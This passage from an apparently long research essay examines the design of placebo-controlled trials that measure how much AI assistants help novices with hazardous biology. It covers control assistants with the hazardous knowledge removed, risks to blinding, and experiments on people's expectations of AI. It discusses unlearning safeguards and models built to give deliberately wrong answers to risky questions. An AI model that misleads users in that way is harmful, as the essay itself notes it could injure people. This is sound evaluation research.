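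Participants in both arms can also find a paper themselves and paste it into the chat. Researchers could reasonably count the assistant's summary as general assistance, because the knowledge came from the internet. O'Brien and colleagues found a safeguard that made models worse at using hazardous passages, but it would also make the control assistant noticeably unable to read certain papers. The ability to use supplied text could also help repair the damage that removing hazardous knowledge does to the assistant's knowledge of textbook biology. If researchers gave the control assistant harmless textbook chapters to consult, it could explain sterile technique without having learned it in training.

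### An assistant for unrelated topics

Experiments on persuasion have used a control assistant that discusses an unrelated subject. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation or, for the control group, discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Arguing against the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Because the control group also chatted with the AI, the researchers could rule out that any pleasant conversation with a chatbot would have had the same effect.

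The design worked because participants had no task to finish, so they could enjoy a conversation about pets without wondering why the AI wasn't helping them. Someone with eight weeks to assemble a piece of DNA would ask about DNA in the first minute, and would easily recognize an assistant that changed the subject as the control. Such an assistant would be inert and would match the time people spend chatting, but it would provide little general assistance. Researchers could loosen the restriction to allow planning, summarizing and basic science, but the assistant would then be a safeguarded model with a list of permitted topics instead of forbidden ones, and it would refuse even more often.

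Trials of health apps have used controls that people can use for the same purpose as the treatment. In *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD*, Kollins and colleagues (2020) gave 348 children either a therapeutic video game or a word game for four weeks. They designed the word game to be just as engaging and to raise similar expectations. The therapeutic game improved scores on a computerized attention test more, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. Without the word game, the researchers might have credited the treatment with all of the improvement in parents' ratings.

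*Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (He et al., 2022) reports a trial close to the three-arm design for uplift. University students used a therapeutic chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or an e-book about depression for a week, and the therapeutic chatbot reduced symptoms more than either alternative. The general-purpose chatbot served as the control assistant because it could hold a conversation but did not deliver the therapy. But it was a different product, so its style, as well as the missing therapy, could have affected the students' results.

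Regulators have not settled what makes a good sham app. The FDA's rule for software that delivers behavioral therapy calls for clinical data to validate the therapy as the software delivers it, but does not require a sham. In 2017 the agency authorized reSET, an app for substance use disorders, after a trial in which the control group received ordinary counseling. In 2020 it authorized the therapeutic video game that Kollins and colleagues had tested against a word game.

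### An assistant that gives wrong answers

Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, has suggested that models could answer high-risk questions with plausible but incorrect information. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may waste time following a convincing wrong answer. A control assistant built this way would seem more expert than any of the other options.

But the harm that makes wrong answers a good deterrent also makes them a bad placebo, because a placebo must not cause harm through the capability under test. Suppose the control assistant in the invented three-arm trial had misled its users, and only 7 percent had succeeded instead of 16 percent. The specific effect would then appear to be 18 points, twice its real size and more than the total effect of 15. Researchers could spot the mistake by comparing the control assistant's users with the internet-only arm, because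 the users would be doing worse than people without an assistant. They could not make that comparison in a trial with only the two assistants.

Participants might catch the control assistant's errors. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, 83 percent of AI users tried to verify the models' answers. Wrong answers about laboratory work could also injure someone.

Training false knowledge into a model is also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI write false versions of thousands of papers on hazardous biology and added them to the training text. The false papers brought no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

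### Tests to pass before the trial

The most promising approach is to build a matched pair of models, using a detachable module or removable experts. The two models could still differ in ways their designers did not intend, so researchers should test both before recruiting participants.

| Property | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time both assistants on the same set of questions | One is regularly faster, or questions on the missing subject get unusually quick replies |
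| Length and format | Count words, lists and headings in the replies | Replies get shorter or plainer when the subject turns hazardous |
| Tone | Ask readers to sort unlabeled replies to ordinary questions | Readers can tell which assistant wrote them |
| General ability | Compare test scores subject by subject, and give both assistants to people doing a harmless task | The control assistant is weaker at textbook biology, or its users do worse |
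| Hazardous score | Use both multiple-choice questions and written answers marked by experts | The control assistant does better than chance, or gives confident false answers |
| Pilot guesses | Let people use one assistant, then ask which they had and why | Guesses are better than chance, and people cite gaps or odd replies |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Researchers can delay the faster assistant's replies and give both assistants the same instructions about length. Matching the format also helps to blind the graders. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so a grader could often have guessed who had used AI. If everyone with an assistant writes in the same style, graders can't use style to tell the two assistant arms apart.

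The hazardous score can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so a control assistant that scores in the 40s may have kept some of the knowledge or may only be good at taking tests. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. A low score can also mislead, because the model may have lost general ability. One unlearning method that Jin and colleagues tested brought Qwen3.5 down to exactly chance on the WMDP questions, but it also cut the MMLU score from 82.4 to 28.1 percent and left the model unable to solve school mathematics problems.

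The most direct way to compare the assistants' general ability is to have two groups of volunteers use them for a harmless task with a similar structure, such as planning and troubleshooting a yeast culture. If the assistants differ only in the hazardous capability, both groups should do equally well. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate, then test enough people to show that the true difference is smaller. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough, because a small test can easily miss a real one.

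The pilot guesses need similar numbers of people. If 100 people try the assistants and no one can tell them apart, about half will guess correctly, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. With 400 people, the margin is 5 points. Some pilot users should work on the real task for several sessions, because an assistant that seems convincing for half an hour may not stay convincing over eight weeks of questions.

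### Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers can run an active placebo trial without lying to participants. A consent form could say that participants will use one of several assistants, that the assistants differ in specialist knowledge, and that participants will find out which one they had after the trial. People who sign it agree to the concealment, as patients do in a drug trial.

Being honest about this encourages participants to look for differences and to doubt their assistant. A real attacker would know which model they were using and might trust it more. Participants with the full assistant could therefore get different results than they would in an open trial, which would make the measured total effect less realistic.

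Telling everyone that they have the newest and best model would raise expectations equally in both arms, but it would be a lie to the control arm. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the research justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Since researchers can conceal which assistant each participant has without lying, an ethics committee would have good reason to insist that they do so.

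The control assistant must also be safe to use in a laboratory. Li and colleagues wrote their questions mainly about knowledge that helps attackers, because removing protective knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would hurt legitimate users. But removal methods are imprecise, so researchers should check that the control assistant still answers safety questions correctly, and staff should teach safety to participants in every arm. Paying a bonus for success could be unfair to participants with the weaker assistant, who will earn less. One solution is to award the bonus to the best performers within each arm.

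Researchers should not debrief anyone until the last participant has finished, so that people cannot warn those still working. They can then tell participants which assistant they had and what kind of knowledge it lacked, without supplying that knowledge. They should also correct any false statements the assistant made about ordinary science or safety. If the assistant was built to give wrong answers to hazardous questions, researchers could not debrief participants fully and honestly without giving them the right answers.

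## The objection that participants can tell the assistants apart

A third position in this debate is that an internet-only trial does mix several effects, but a placebo could not separate them. On this view, participants would notice the control assistant's missing knowledge, however closely its speed, tone and planning skill matched the full assistant's. They would then expect less help than participants with the full assistant, and the difference between the two arms would again include an expectancy effect.

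A drug's side effects and its treatment effect can come from separate actions on the body, so researchers can copy the side effects without the treatment effect. This is harder with an AI assistant because it helps mainly through its answers, which the participant sees. Suppose a participant asks why two pieces of DNA will not join. If the control assistant gives the real reason, it supplies the help that researchers meant to withhold. If it doesn't, the participant gets a vague answer, a wrong one or an admission of ignorance. Psychedelic trials for depression have a similar problem, since the experience that reveals the drug may also relieve the depression.

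### How participants could find out

Many volunteers will have used commercial assistants before the trial and will have some idea of how good they are. Active Site's four-hour course, as Hong and colleagues describe it, included practice with images, documents and hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. A course like this helps people use an assistant well but also trains them to look for its mistakes. Active Site's participants could also switch between models from three companies or use several at once. A trial with a placebo would need a control version of every model, or would have to take away a choice that ordinary users have.

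Long trials also give participants many chances to tell the assistants apart. Active Site's AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and participants attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to about 850 prompts each. If one reply in a hundred, at random, exposed the control assistant, a typical user would see eight or nine such replies. Someone who used the assistant for a single day would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any.

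Participants can also test an assistant deliberately. Someone who has found a technical detail in a paper can ask the assistant for it and check whether the answer matches. A consent form that mentions differences in specialist knowledge gives them a reason to try. They could also ask a neighbor's assistant the same question. Active Site's two arms worked in separate spaces, and a trial with two assistants would need the same separation.

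Failed attempts may also help participants tell the assistants apart. One of Active Site's tasks was to assemble two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Participants could submit up to four samples of each plasmid a day for sequencing and get results within 24 hours. A user of the control assistant could therefore learn by the next day that a plan had not worked.

But a failed assembly has many possible causes, including an unsteady hand, and the sequencing result doesn't show which one was responsible. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that novices take weeks to months to recognize common failures, such as contamination or a low yield, and years to diagnose failures that no manual covers. These estimates are based on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on measurements. If they are roughly right, eight weeks is long enough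 for many participants to see that something has gone wrong, but often too short to work out whether the assistant caused it.

### Guessing from success

Even if participants guess their arm correctly, the placebo may not have failed. They may have guessed because the treatment worked, not because of side effects, which is called unblinding by efficacy. If a drug cures most of the people who take it and a placebo cures hardly anyone, the cured patients will guess that they had the drug. In *Turning a blind eye*, Senn (2004) objected to a definition of "double blind" that required patients, investigators and assessors to remain unaware of the assignments throughout a trial, because in a successful trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy".

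Researchers who ask participants to guess which assistant they used may therefore misread the answers. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) discusses three reviews of medical trials. In each review, few trials had tested their blinding, and it had succeeded in half of those or fewer. The reviewers wanted more testing, but Sackett called it a "mug's game".

*Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes the example behind this view. In a trial of two stroke-prevention drugs, aspirin and sulfinpyrazone, the doctors did not know which drug each patient was taking. They had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that the patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. A researcher who took the doctors' guesses as evidence about side effects or leaked assignments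 would have been wrong, because the guesses reflected their hunch and the patients' results.

Webster and colleagues reply that the guesses are informative anyway. If beliefs about the treatment differ between the arms, they could distort the results even when they are mistaken, and if they are the same in both arms, they can't explain a difference in results. This is a good reply when people form their beliefs before the outcome, but much weaker when they form them afterward, because a belief formed after finishing a task can't have helped someone finish it.

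### A worked example with Bang's index

Researchers often summarize guesses with an index that the statistician Heejung Bang proposed in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give a formula for each arm that amounts to:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all participants in the arm

Anyone who answers "don't know" counts only in the total. The index is +1 if everyone in the arm guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses incorrectly, and 0 if there are as many correct guesses as incorrect ones. By a rough convention, blinding has succeeded if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 by a looser standard.

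In the invented trial, 25 percent of people succeed with the full assistant and 16 percent with the control assistant. Suppose people's beliefs about which assistant they have don't affect their work. At the end, everyone who succeeded guesses that they had the full assistant, and everyone who failed guesses that they had the control.

| Arm | Guess "full" | Guess "control" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|
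| Full assistant | 25% | 75% | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 |
| Control assistant | 16% | 84% | 0.84 − 0.16 = +0.68 |

Both figures are far outside the conventional limits. People in the control arm concluded that they had the control assistant because they failed, and they had noticed nothing else about it, so the +0.68 does not prove that they recognized it. Most people in the other arm also failed and wrongly concluded that they had the control assistant.

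The same table could come from a trial in which the two assistants were equally useful and belief alone caused the difference in success rates. Something in the full assistant's style might convince 25 percent of its users that they have the better assistant, compared with 16 percent of the control assistant's users. If everyone who is convinced persists until they succeed, and everyone else gives up, the guesses and success rates would be the same. Guesses collected at the end can't show whether belief came before or after success.

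Adjusting the results for people's guesses doesn't solve this problem. In the table, everyone who guessed "full" succeeded, whichever assistant they had, and everyone who guessed "control" failed. An analyst who compared the arms within each group of guessers would find no difference and conclude that the hazardous capability had no effect. In the first version of the story, that conclusion would be wrong, because the capability had a real effect of 9 percentage points.

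Such an analysis makes more sense when participants base their guesses on something unrelated to the outcome. Webster and colleagues describe a trial in which vitamin C appeared to help with colds. The vitamin tasted sour and the lactose placebo tasted sweet, so some participants knew which they had. Among those who stayed blinded, vitamin C had no benefit. In an uplift trial, a refusal or a strange turn of phrase could similarly reveal the control assistant.

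Comparing the arms is more useful than judging each one alone. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) takes the percentage of people in the treatment arm who guess that they had the treatment and subtracts the percentage who guess this in the control arm. In one acupuncture trial it discusses, 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture guessed "real", as did 36 of 45 who had a sham version. Bang's index counts this as a failure in both arms, because most people in each arm guessed "real". But the guesses hardly depended on which treatment people had received, so they give little reason to suspect bias.

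In the invented trial, the gap in "full" guesses is 25 − 16 = 9 percentage points, the same as the specific effect. Success alone could not produce a larger gap. Suppose that a fraction s of the people who succeed guess "full", along with a fraction f of those who fail, and that these fractions are the same in both arms. The gap is then:

(s − f) × (25 − 16)

Since s − f is at most 1, the gap is at most 9 points. If 80 percent of people with the full assistant and 30 percent of people with the control guessed "full", participants must have been using other clues as well. With 100 people in each arm, the margin of error for the gap would be about 11 points, so a trial of that size would detect only a gap well above 9 points.

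The other clues could still be signs of efficacy, such as good answers along the way. Webster and colleagues recommend asking people why they guessed as they did, but in an uplift trial many of the reasons would be hard to classify. "It refused to answer" points to a flaw in the placebo, but "it knew exactly which DNA to use" describes both how the participant recognized the assistant and how it helped.

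Asking participants to guess which assistant they have before they see any results would prevent them from basing the guess on their final success. Webster and colleagues warn that a badly timed question may make people suspicious and cause the unblinding it is meant to detect. They also cite research in which asking six times during a trial gave results not significantly different from asking twice, which suggests that asking once early and once late would usually be enough.

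A participant whose first step works may decide that they have the full assistant and try harder at the second step. Part of the specific effect would then come through that belief. It would be reasonable to count this part as an effect of the hazardous capability, since the capability led to the early success, but its size might differ for a user who knew from the start which assistant they had.

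### Whether novices can judge technical advice

The best reply to this objection is that a gap in an assistant's knowledge matters only if participants can notice it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize wrong or incomplete answers, or to ask the right follow-up questions. Their records of the DNA-assembly task fit this explanation. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. AI users requested their first materials sooner than people in the internet-only arm, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

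*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of that task by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, using the AI users' transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17, along with a suitable method for joining them. This part of the task needed only a computer, so an AI should have been especially useful for it.

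By the original count, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments that included the right ones. Because only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids, this count made the laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues then checked which fragments each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the laboratory stage. The 12 who did were 41 percent of those 29, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

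Just over half (31 of the 60) ended the task with a plan that could not work, even though they could have had sequencing results within a day. This is good evidence that novices often fail to find a technical mistake, but weaker evidence that they would not recognize a control assistant. Although the models frequently gave incorrect advice, some of the wrong choices may have been the participants' own, and people who gave up early had little feedback to learn from. Everyone in the AI arm also had the same set of models, so nobody had to work out which kind of assistant they were using.

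People can also lose confidence in an assistant without knowing where it went wrong. As Active Site's AI users lost confidence in the models, internet-only participants became more convinced that AI would have helped. A similar loss of confidence in both assistant arms would do little harm to a placebo trial. But if the control assistant's users lost confidence faster, they might stop asking it questions, and the specific effect would include the difference in effort.

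This risk probably grows as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested did better than the median human expert on all three tasks, including DNA fragment design. In 2025, a control assistant could have gone unnoticed because other models were often wrong too. Today, users of the full assistant would more often see their experiments work, and users of the control assistant would have more reason to wonder why theirs did not. Researchers could remove this clue by counting fragment design as general assistance and leaving it in the control assistant, but the trial would then measure a narrower hazardous capability.

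The reply has another weakness. Novices' inability to judge advice best hides a control assistant that gives wrong answers, but such an assistant isn't inert. An assistant that admits ignorance is closer to inert, but novices can easily notice the admission. The most promising compromise is an answer that is true but incomplete, such as a general explanation of how DNA fragments join that omits the detail needed for the specific fragments. A novice might be satisfied with that answer, but no published uplift trial appears to have tested whether novices would mistake such answers for the full assistant's.

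### Written plans and laboratory work

Blinding is most likely to work when novices spend a few hours writing a plan and graders mark it after the novices have left. The participants see only text, never learn whether the plan works, and have little time to come across a reply that reveals which assistant they are using. If the trial allows it, they can still check the assistant's statements online, and they may notice that it left out a detail they find elsewhere.

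Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include data from a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation had come from an AI or from a sonographer, a specialist who performs ultrasound scans. More than 40 percent in each arm answered "don't know", the most common response, and Bang's index was 0.07 in the AI arm and 0.09 in the sonographer arm, so even experts could barely tell the two apart. This is somewhat encouraging, but the cardiologists were judging a finished interpretation, whereas participants in an uplift trial can keep asking questions until the assistant reaches the limit of its knowledge.

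The participants' expertise also matters. Hong and colleagues note that people who know a field can evaluate an AI's suggestions critically and ask precise questions. The trained biologists in AI companies' trials would probably recognize a control assistant during a short planning task, especially if they asked about a procedure they had carried out themselves.

Long laboratory trials are hard to blind, even with novices, because participants see how their experiments turn out and have weeks to check the assistant's answers online. Researchers could reduce this feedback by having laboratory staff carry out participants' written instructions and not telling participants the results. This would still test whether the plans work, but it would be less realistic because participants couldn't ask the assistant about a failed experiment, which may be where the hazardous capability helps most.

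### Equal expectations

Blinding is a way to equalize expectations between groups, but a control group can look well designed without doing so. In psychology, an "active control" is an activity that takes as much time as the treatment. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) argues that an active control is better than giving the control group nothing, but that researchers can attribute a difference to the treatment only if both groups expect the same improvement.

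Researchers illustrated the problem with studies in which people who trained on action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who trained on other games. The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes two surveys they ran, each of 200 people. Participants watched a short video of the action game *Unreal Tournament* or one of two common control games, *Tetris* and *The Sims*. They then learned about the tests and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. They expected more improvement from the action game on exactly the tests where earlier studies had found larger gains from it.

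The match doesn't prove that expectations caused the gains. People may have seen that a fast shooting game exercises quick attention and sensibly predicted the gains. But the studies could not rule out expectation, even though both groups had spent the same amount of time on a game. People in the surveys formed different expectations for different tests just by watching the game, without having to guess which group they were in.

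An uplift trial could have the same problem. Two groups might be equally sure that they are using an advanced AI and equally confident that it can draw up a schedule, while one group expects much less help with a specialist step. A participant with the control assistant might never suspect a placebo and conclude instead that AI isn't much good at virology. The blinding would then seem successful based on participants' guesses, even though expectations differed at the step the trial was designed to study. Researchers would need to match expectations for each important part of the task, not just for the assistant as a whole.

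Boot and colleagues suggest measuring what a separate group of people expects from each activity before the trial. They also suggest misleading participants so that the control group expects more improvement than the treatment group. If the treatment group still does better, expectation is an unlikely explanation. With AI assistants, participants would probably be more likely to keep believing a false description during a short planning task than over weeks of disappointing answers. This approach would also require deception that a trial can otherwise avoid.

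### How much of the analogy survives

The analogy with active placebos holds best for what participants believe before they start. If everyone has an assistant and nobody knows which one, both groups begin with similar expectations, and neither has reason to think that only the other group got AI. Researchers can also copy the chat window, speed and tone without the hazardous capability, much as atropine can reproduce a drug's dry mouth without its intended effect.

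An active placebo control does not equalize the beliefs that participants form by using the assistant, because they can see the hazardous capability in its answers. In a short planning trial with novices, those beliefs might stay similar enough for the control assistant to work as a placebo. In a long laboratory trial, or one with trained biologists, researchers should assume that many participants will notice a difference and treat the trial as an unblinded comparison of two assistants. They could not then attribute the whole specific effect to the hazardous capability, because participants' beliefs might explain part of it. The comparison would still hold general assistance roughly constant, which a comparison with an internet-only arm cannot do.

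## How much expecting help from AI changes performance

A placebo can remove only the bias that expectation creates. If expecting help from an AI barely changes how well people perform, hiding which assistant each participant has would remove little bias.

The most direct evidence comes from sham-AI experiments, in which researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Apart from chance, any change in results must come from that belief. These experiments are much shorter and simpler than uplift trials, but many score people objectively, so they can separate perceived performance from actual performance.

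### Sham AI on short tasks

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each English word. In their first experiment, they told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles, either by tracking errors or by reading stress from a webcam. They told a control group to expect no adjustment. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people and analyzed 255, mostly because many failed questions about the instructions.

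People with the error-tracking AI had higher expectations for their performance than the control group, and they also rated it more highly afterward. But they solved 71.1 percent of the puzzles, compared with 70.6 percent in the control group and 67.6 percent in the webcam group. Neither the AI group's result nor the webcam group's was statistically significantly different from the control group's.

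Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people for the second experiment and analyzed data from 75. Each participant solved 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it off. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design with a faster task. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters they had seen. The researchers told participants that an AI would adapt the pace of the task to stress signals from electrodes on their skin.

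In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They described the mouse as unassisted in one round, guided by a predictive AI in another, and guided by an AI with a body sensor in a third. They staged a small setup error to make the story convincing, and no participant suspected the deception.

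| Experiment | Expected with AI | Expected without AI | Achieved with AI | Achieved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, second experiment | 61% solved | 53% solved | 61.2% solved | 60.8% solved |
| Letter recognition | 71% correct | 65% correct | 90.1% correct | 89.4% correct |
| Computer mouse | 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 5.57 to 5.60 bits per second | 5.54 bits per second |

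The expectation figures for letter recognition are averages of people's estimates from before and after the task. Bits per second is a standard measure that combines speed and accuracy. In each experiment, people expected a clear benefit from the AI and got almost none. Some of the students still said that the mouse felt smoother and faster with AI, although their ratings of its usability did not improve.

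The near-zero averages are less precise than they look. Kosch and colleagues planned their second experiment to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points, but people's scores varied much more between the two rounds than expected. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 points worse with the sham AI to 6 points better. The experiment rules out a large average effect, but not one of 5 points, which would matter in a trial like Active Site's.

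In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people who expected the most extra benefit from the AI tended to improve the most with it (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Strong expectations may have helped them, but practice could produce the same pattern. Someone who notices that they are getting better at the puzzles will expect a higher score in the second round and probably earn one, whichever round supposedly has the AI.

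### A small gain that a warning did not remove

Kloft and colleagues found that participants performed slightly better with the sham AI on. They answered in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 with it off, a gain of only about 1 percent. They were also slightly more accurate, so they had not gained speed by giving up accuracy. Practice had a larger effect, making participants 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

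It is also unclear whether belief caused the gain. After learning about the deception, 10 of the 64 people in the main analysis said they had not believed in the AI, and 27 said they had believed only partly. If belief made people faster, the believers should have gained the most, but the researchers found no such pattern. They could easily have missed one with so few people, and some participants may have falsely claimed that they had doubted the AI.

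Kloft and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a negative description of the AI would reverse the effect. They told about half of the participants that the AI was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress in earlier users. These participants still expected to do better with the AI, and they performed about as well as those who had read a positive description.

A follow-up online survey of 90 people suggests that some participants had not absorbed the warning. Respondents who had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing no longer expected significantly more correct answers with the AI, though they still expected to be faster. The survey did not include the letter task, so it shows only that careful reading lowers expectations.

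This is a problem for a trial that warns some people not to expect much from their assistant, to separate the effect of expectation from that of general assistance, because many might ignore the warning. Researchers would have to check that people understood the warning and ask what they expected after receiving it. Otherwise, similar results with and without the warning could mean either that expectation doesn't affect performance or that the warning didn't change what people expected.

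### Taking more risks

Expectation may change what people attempt more than how well they do it. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023), participants played a card game in which most cards earned points but a few lost many. They saw the cards briefly before a rapid shuffle, then chose how many to turn over. The researchers told them that in one of two rounds, an AI would read their brain activity through an electrode cap and play inaudible sounds to improve their thinking, but no sounds were played in either round.

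Villa and colleagues recruited 30 people and analyzed data from 27. Participants whose expectations rose took more risks when they thought the sounds were on. The experiment could not show whether anyone played better, because the shuffle was too fast to follow and the researchers had rigged the outcomes. The researchers also reported that belief in the enhancement lasted after the game, but the evidence for this is weak. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their agreement that it had improved their performance at 4.1 on average. The researchers treated 3 as neutral, although the middle of the scale is 4.

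In an uplift trial, this boldness could help or hurt. Active Site let participants try each task as often as they liked, so someone with the confidence to start an unfamiliar procedure would have more chances to succeed. If a failed attempt used up scarce materials, overconfidence would hurt performance. A puzzle with a 45-second limit or a letter on a screen gives people almost no choice about whether to start or try again, so these tasks could miss much of expectation's effect over several weeks.

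### An assistant that answers back

When people use a real assistant, their beliefs can also change what they type, and therefore what the assistant writes back. The sham-AI experiments could not measure this possible effect, because their participants had no AI to talk to.

Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an experiment by MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which 300 people tried a chatbot as a mental health companion for 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it was empathetic, and a third that it was manipulative and only acted nice to sell a service. Half the participants talked to GPT-3, and half to ELIZA, which follows simple rules.

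Most people who used GPT-3 reported the kind of experience the chatbot's description had led them to expect, even though they all had the same model. Those who thought the chatbot cared wrote more warmly, and its replies became warmer, while those who thought it was manipulative wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. The descriptions had no such effect on conversations with ELIZA.

A simple placeholder program would therefore measure expectancy effects poorly in an uplift trial, even if participants believed in it. It could show whether belief alone makes people work harder, but not whether belief leads them to get more out of a capable assistant. Someone who thinks an assistant is an expert may upload a photograph of their dying cells and ask three follow-up questions. They would probably get more help from the same model than someone who asks one vague question and gives up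 because they think it only completes text. A control assistant built from a modern model could respond to such differences, which is another reason to prefer it to a scripted program.

The GPT-3 experiment measured ratings and tone, so it does not show that higher expectations lead to more correct answers. Recent experiments do not show this either. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), people chose between an assistant rated five stars for performance and one rated three, without knowing that both were GPT-4o mini. For 173 of them, the assistants also had energy labels, with the better label on the three-star assistant. In this group, the 105 people who chose the five-star assistant reported more satisfaction and higher quality than the 68 who chose the three-star one.

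The two groups sent similar numbers of prompts of similar length, but the comparison had little power to detect a difference in either. Participants also chose their own label, so people who cared more about energy than performance may have been harder to please. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) instead assigned descriptions experimentally. Telling people that an AI companion did or did not have a mind changed how companionable they found it after 15 minutes, but ratings of companionship can't be scored as right or wrong.

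### Feeling faster and being faster

In trials with real assistants, people's impressions can be far from their results. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use.

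The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

High expectations therefore did not guarantee better performance, even among people who kept believing in the tool. But METR did not vary what the programmers believed, so the trial can't isolate the effect of their expectations. Enthusiasm might have reduced the slowdown by making them work harder. It might also have added to the slowdown by leading them to keep prompting the AI when writing the code themselves would have been quicker.

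METR reported early results from a larger trial in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for returning programmers is close to the speedup that participants wrongly believed they had in 2025, so the gap between perceived and measured speed may be smaller with newer tools.

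However, many programmers in the newer trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so METR thought its estimates probably understated the benefit. Their beliefs about AI distorted the result by changing which tasks entered the trial, without necessarily changing how well anyone worked. An uplift trial with fixed tasks avoids this problem, but people who dislike working without AI could still refuse to join or drop out.

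### Beliefs and effort in Active Site's trial

Active Site's trial is the best place to look for such reactions because it lasted eight weeks and had objective outcomes. Early in the trial, participants in both arms rated AI as useful, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale in the internet-only arm and 3.8 in the AI arm. The internet-only participants therefore had reason to feel they were missing something.

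In weeks 2 and 8, Hong and colleagues asked participants in the AI arm how much AI had helped them, and those in the internet-only arm how much it would have helped. Between the two surveys, the AI arm's ratings fell, while the internet-only arm's rose significantly. If these beliefs strongly affected effort, the internet-only arm should have become more discouraged as the trial went on.

Participants' reports of their workload show no sign of this:

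| Average rating | Internet-only, week 1 | Internet-only, week 8 | AI arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Effort and frustration fell in both arms. By the end, the internet-only arm reported slightly more effort than the AI arm, the opposite of what we would expect if the internet-only arm were demoralized. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. It could also be due to mild rivalry, or to the assistant making the work easier.

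Attendance is evidence that does not depend on self-reports. The trial's attendance standard was met by 64 of 76 people in the internet-only arm and 64 of 77 in the AI arm. Demoralization severe enough to make people quit would have lowered attendance. But participants earned an hourly wage, so a discouraged person had good reason to keep coming and do less work.

AI users started more of the tasks and got further through them. Greater confidence could explain this, but so could useful advice about how to begin. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the people with higher expectations at the start of a task were also the ones with an assistant.

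### Brain training and cowpea seeds

Research outside AI has found larger expectancy effects on objective measures. In *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), Foroughi, Monfort and colleagues used two flyers to recruit 50 people. One advertised brain training and mentioned studies in which it had raised intelligence. The other offered course credit for taking part in a study. Both groups then did the same hour of memory training.

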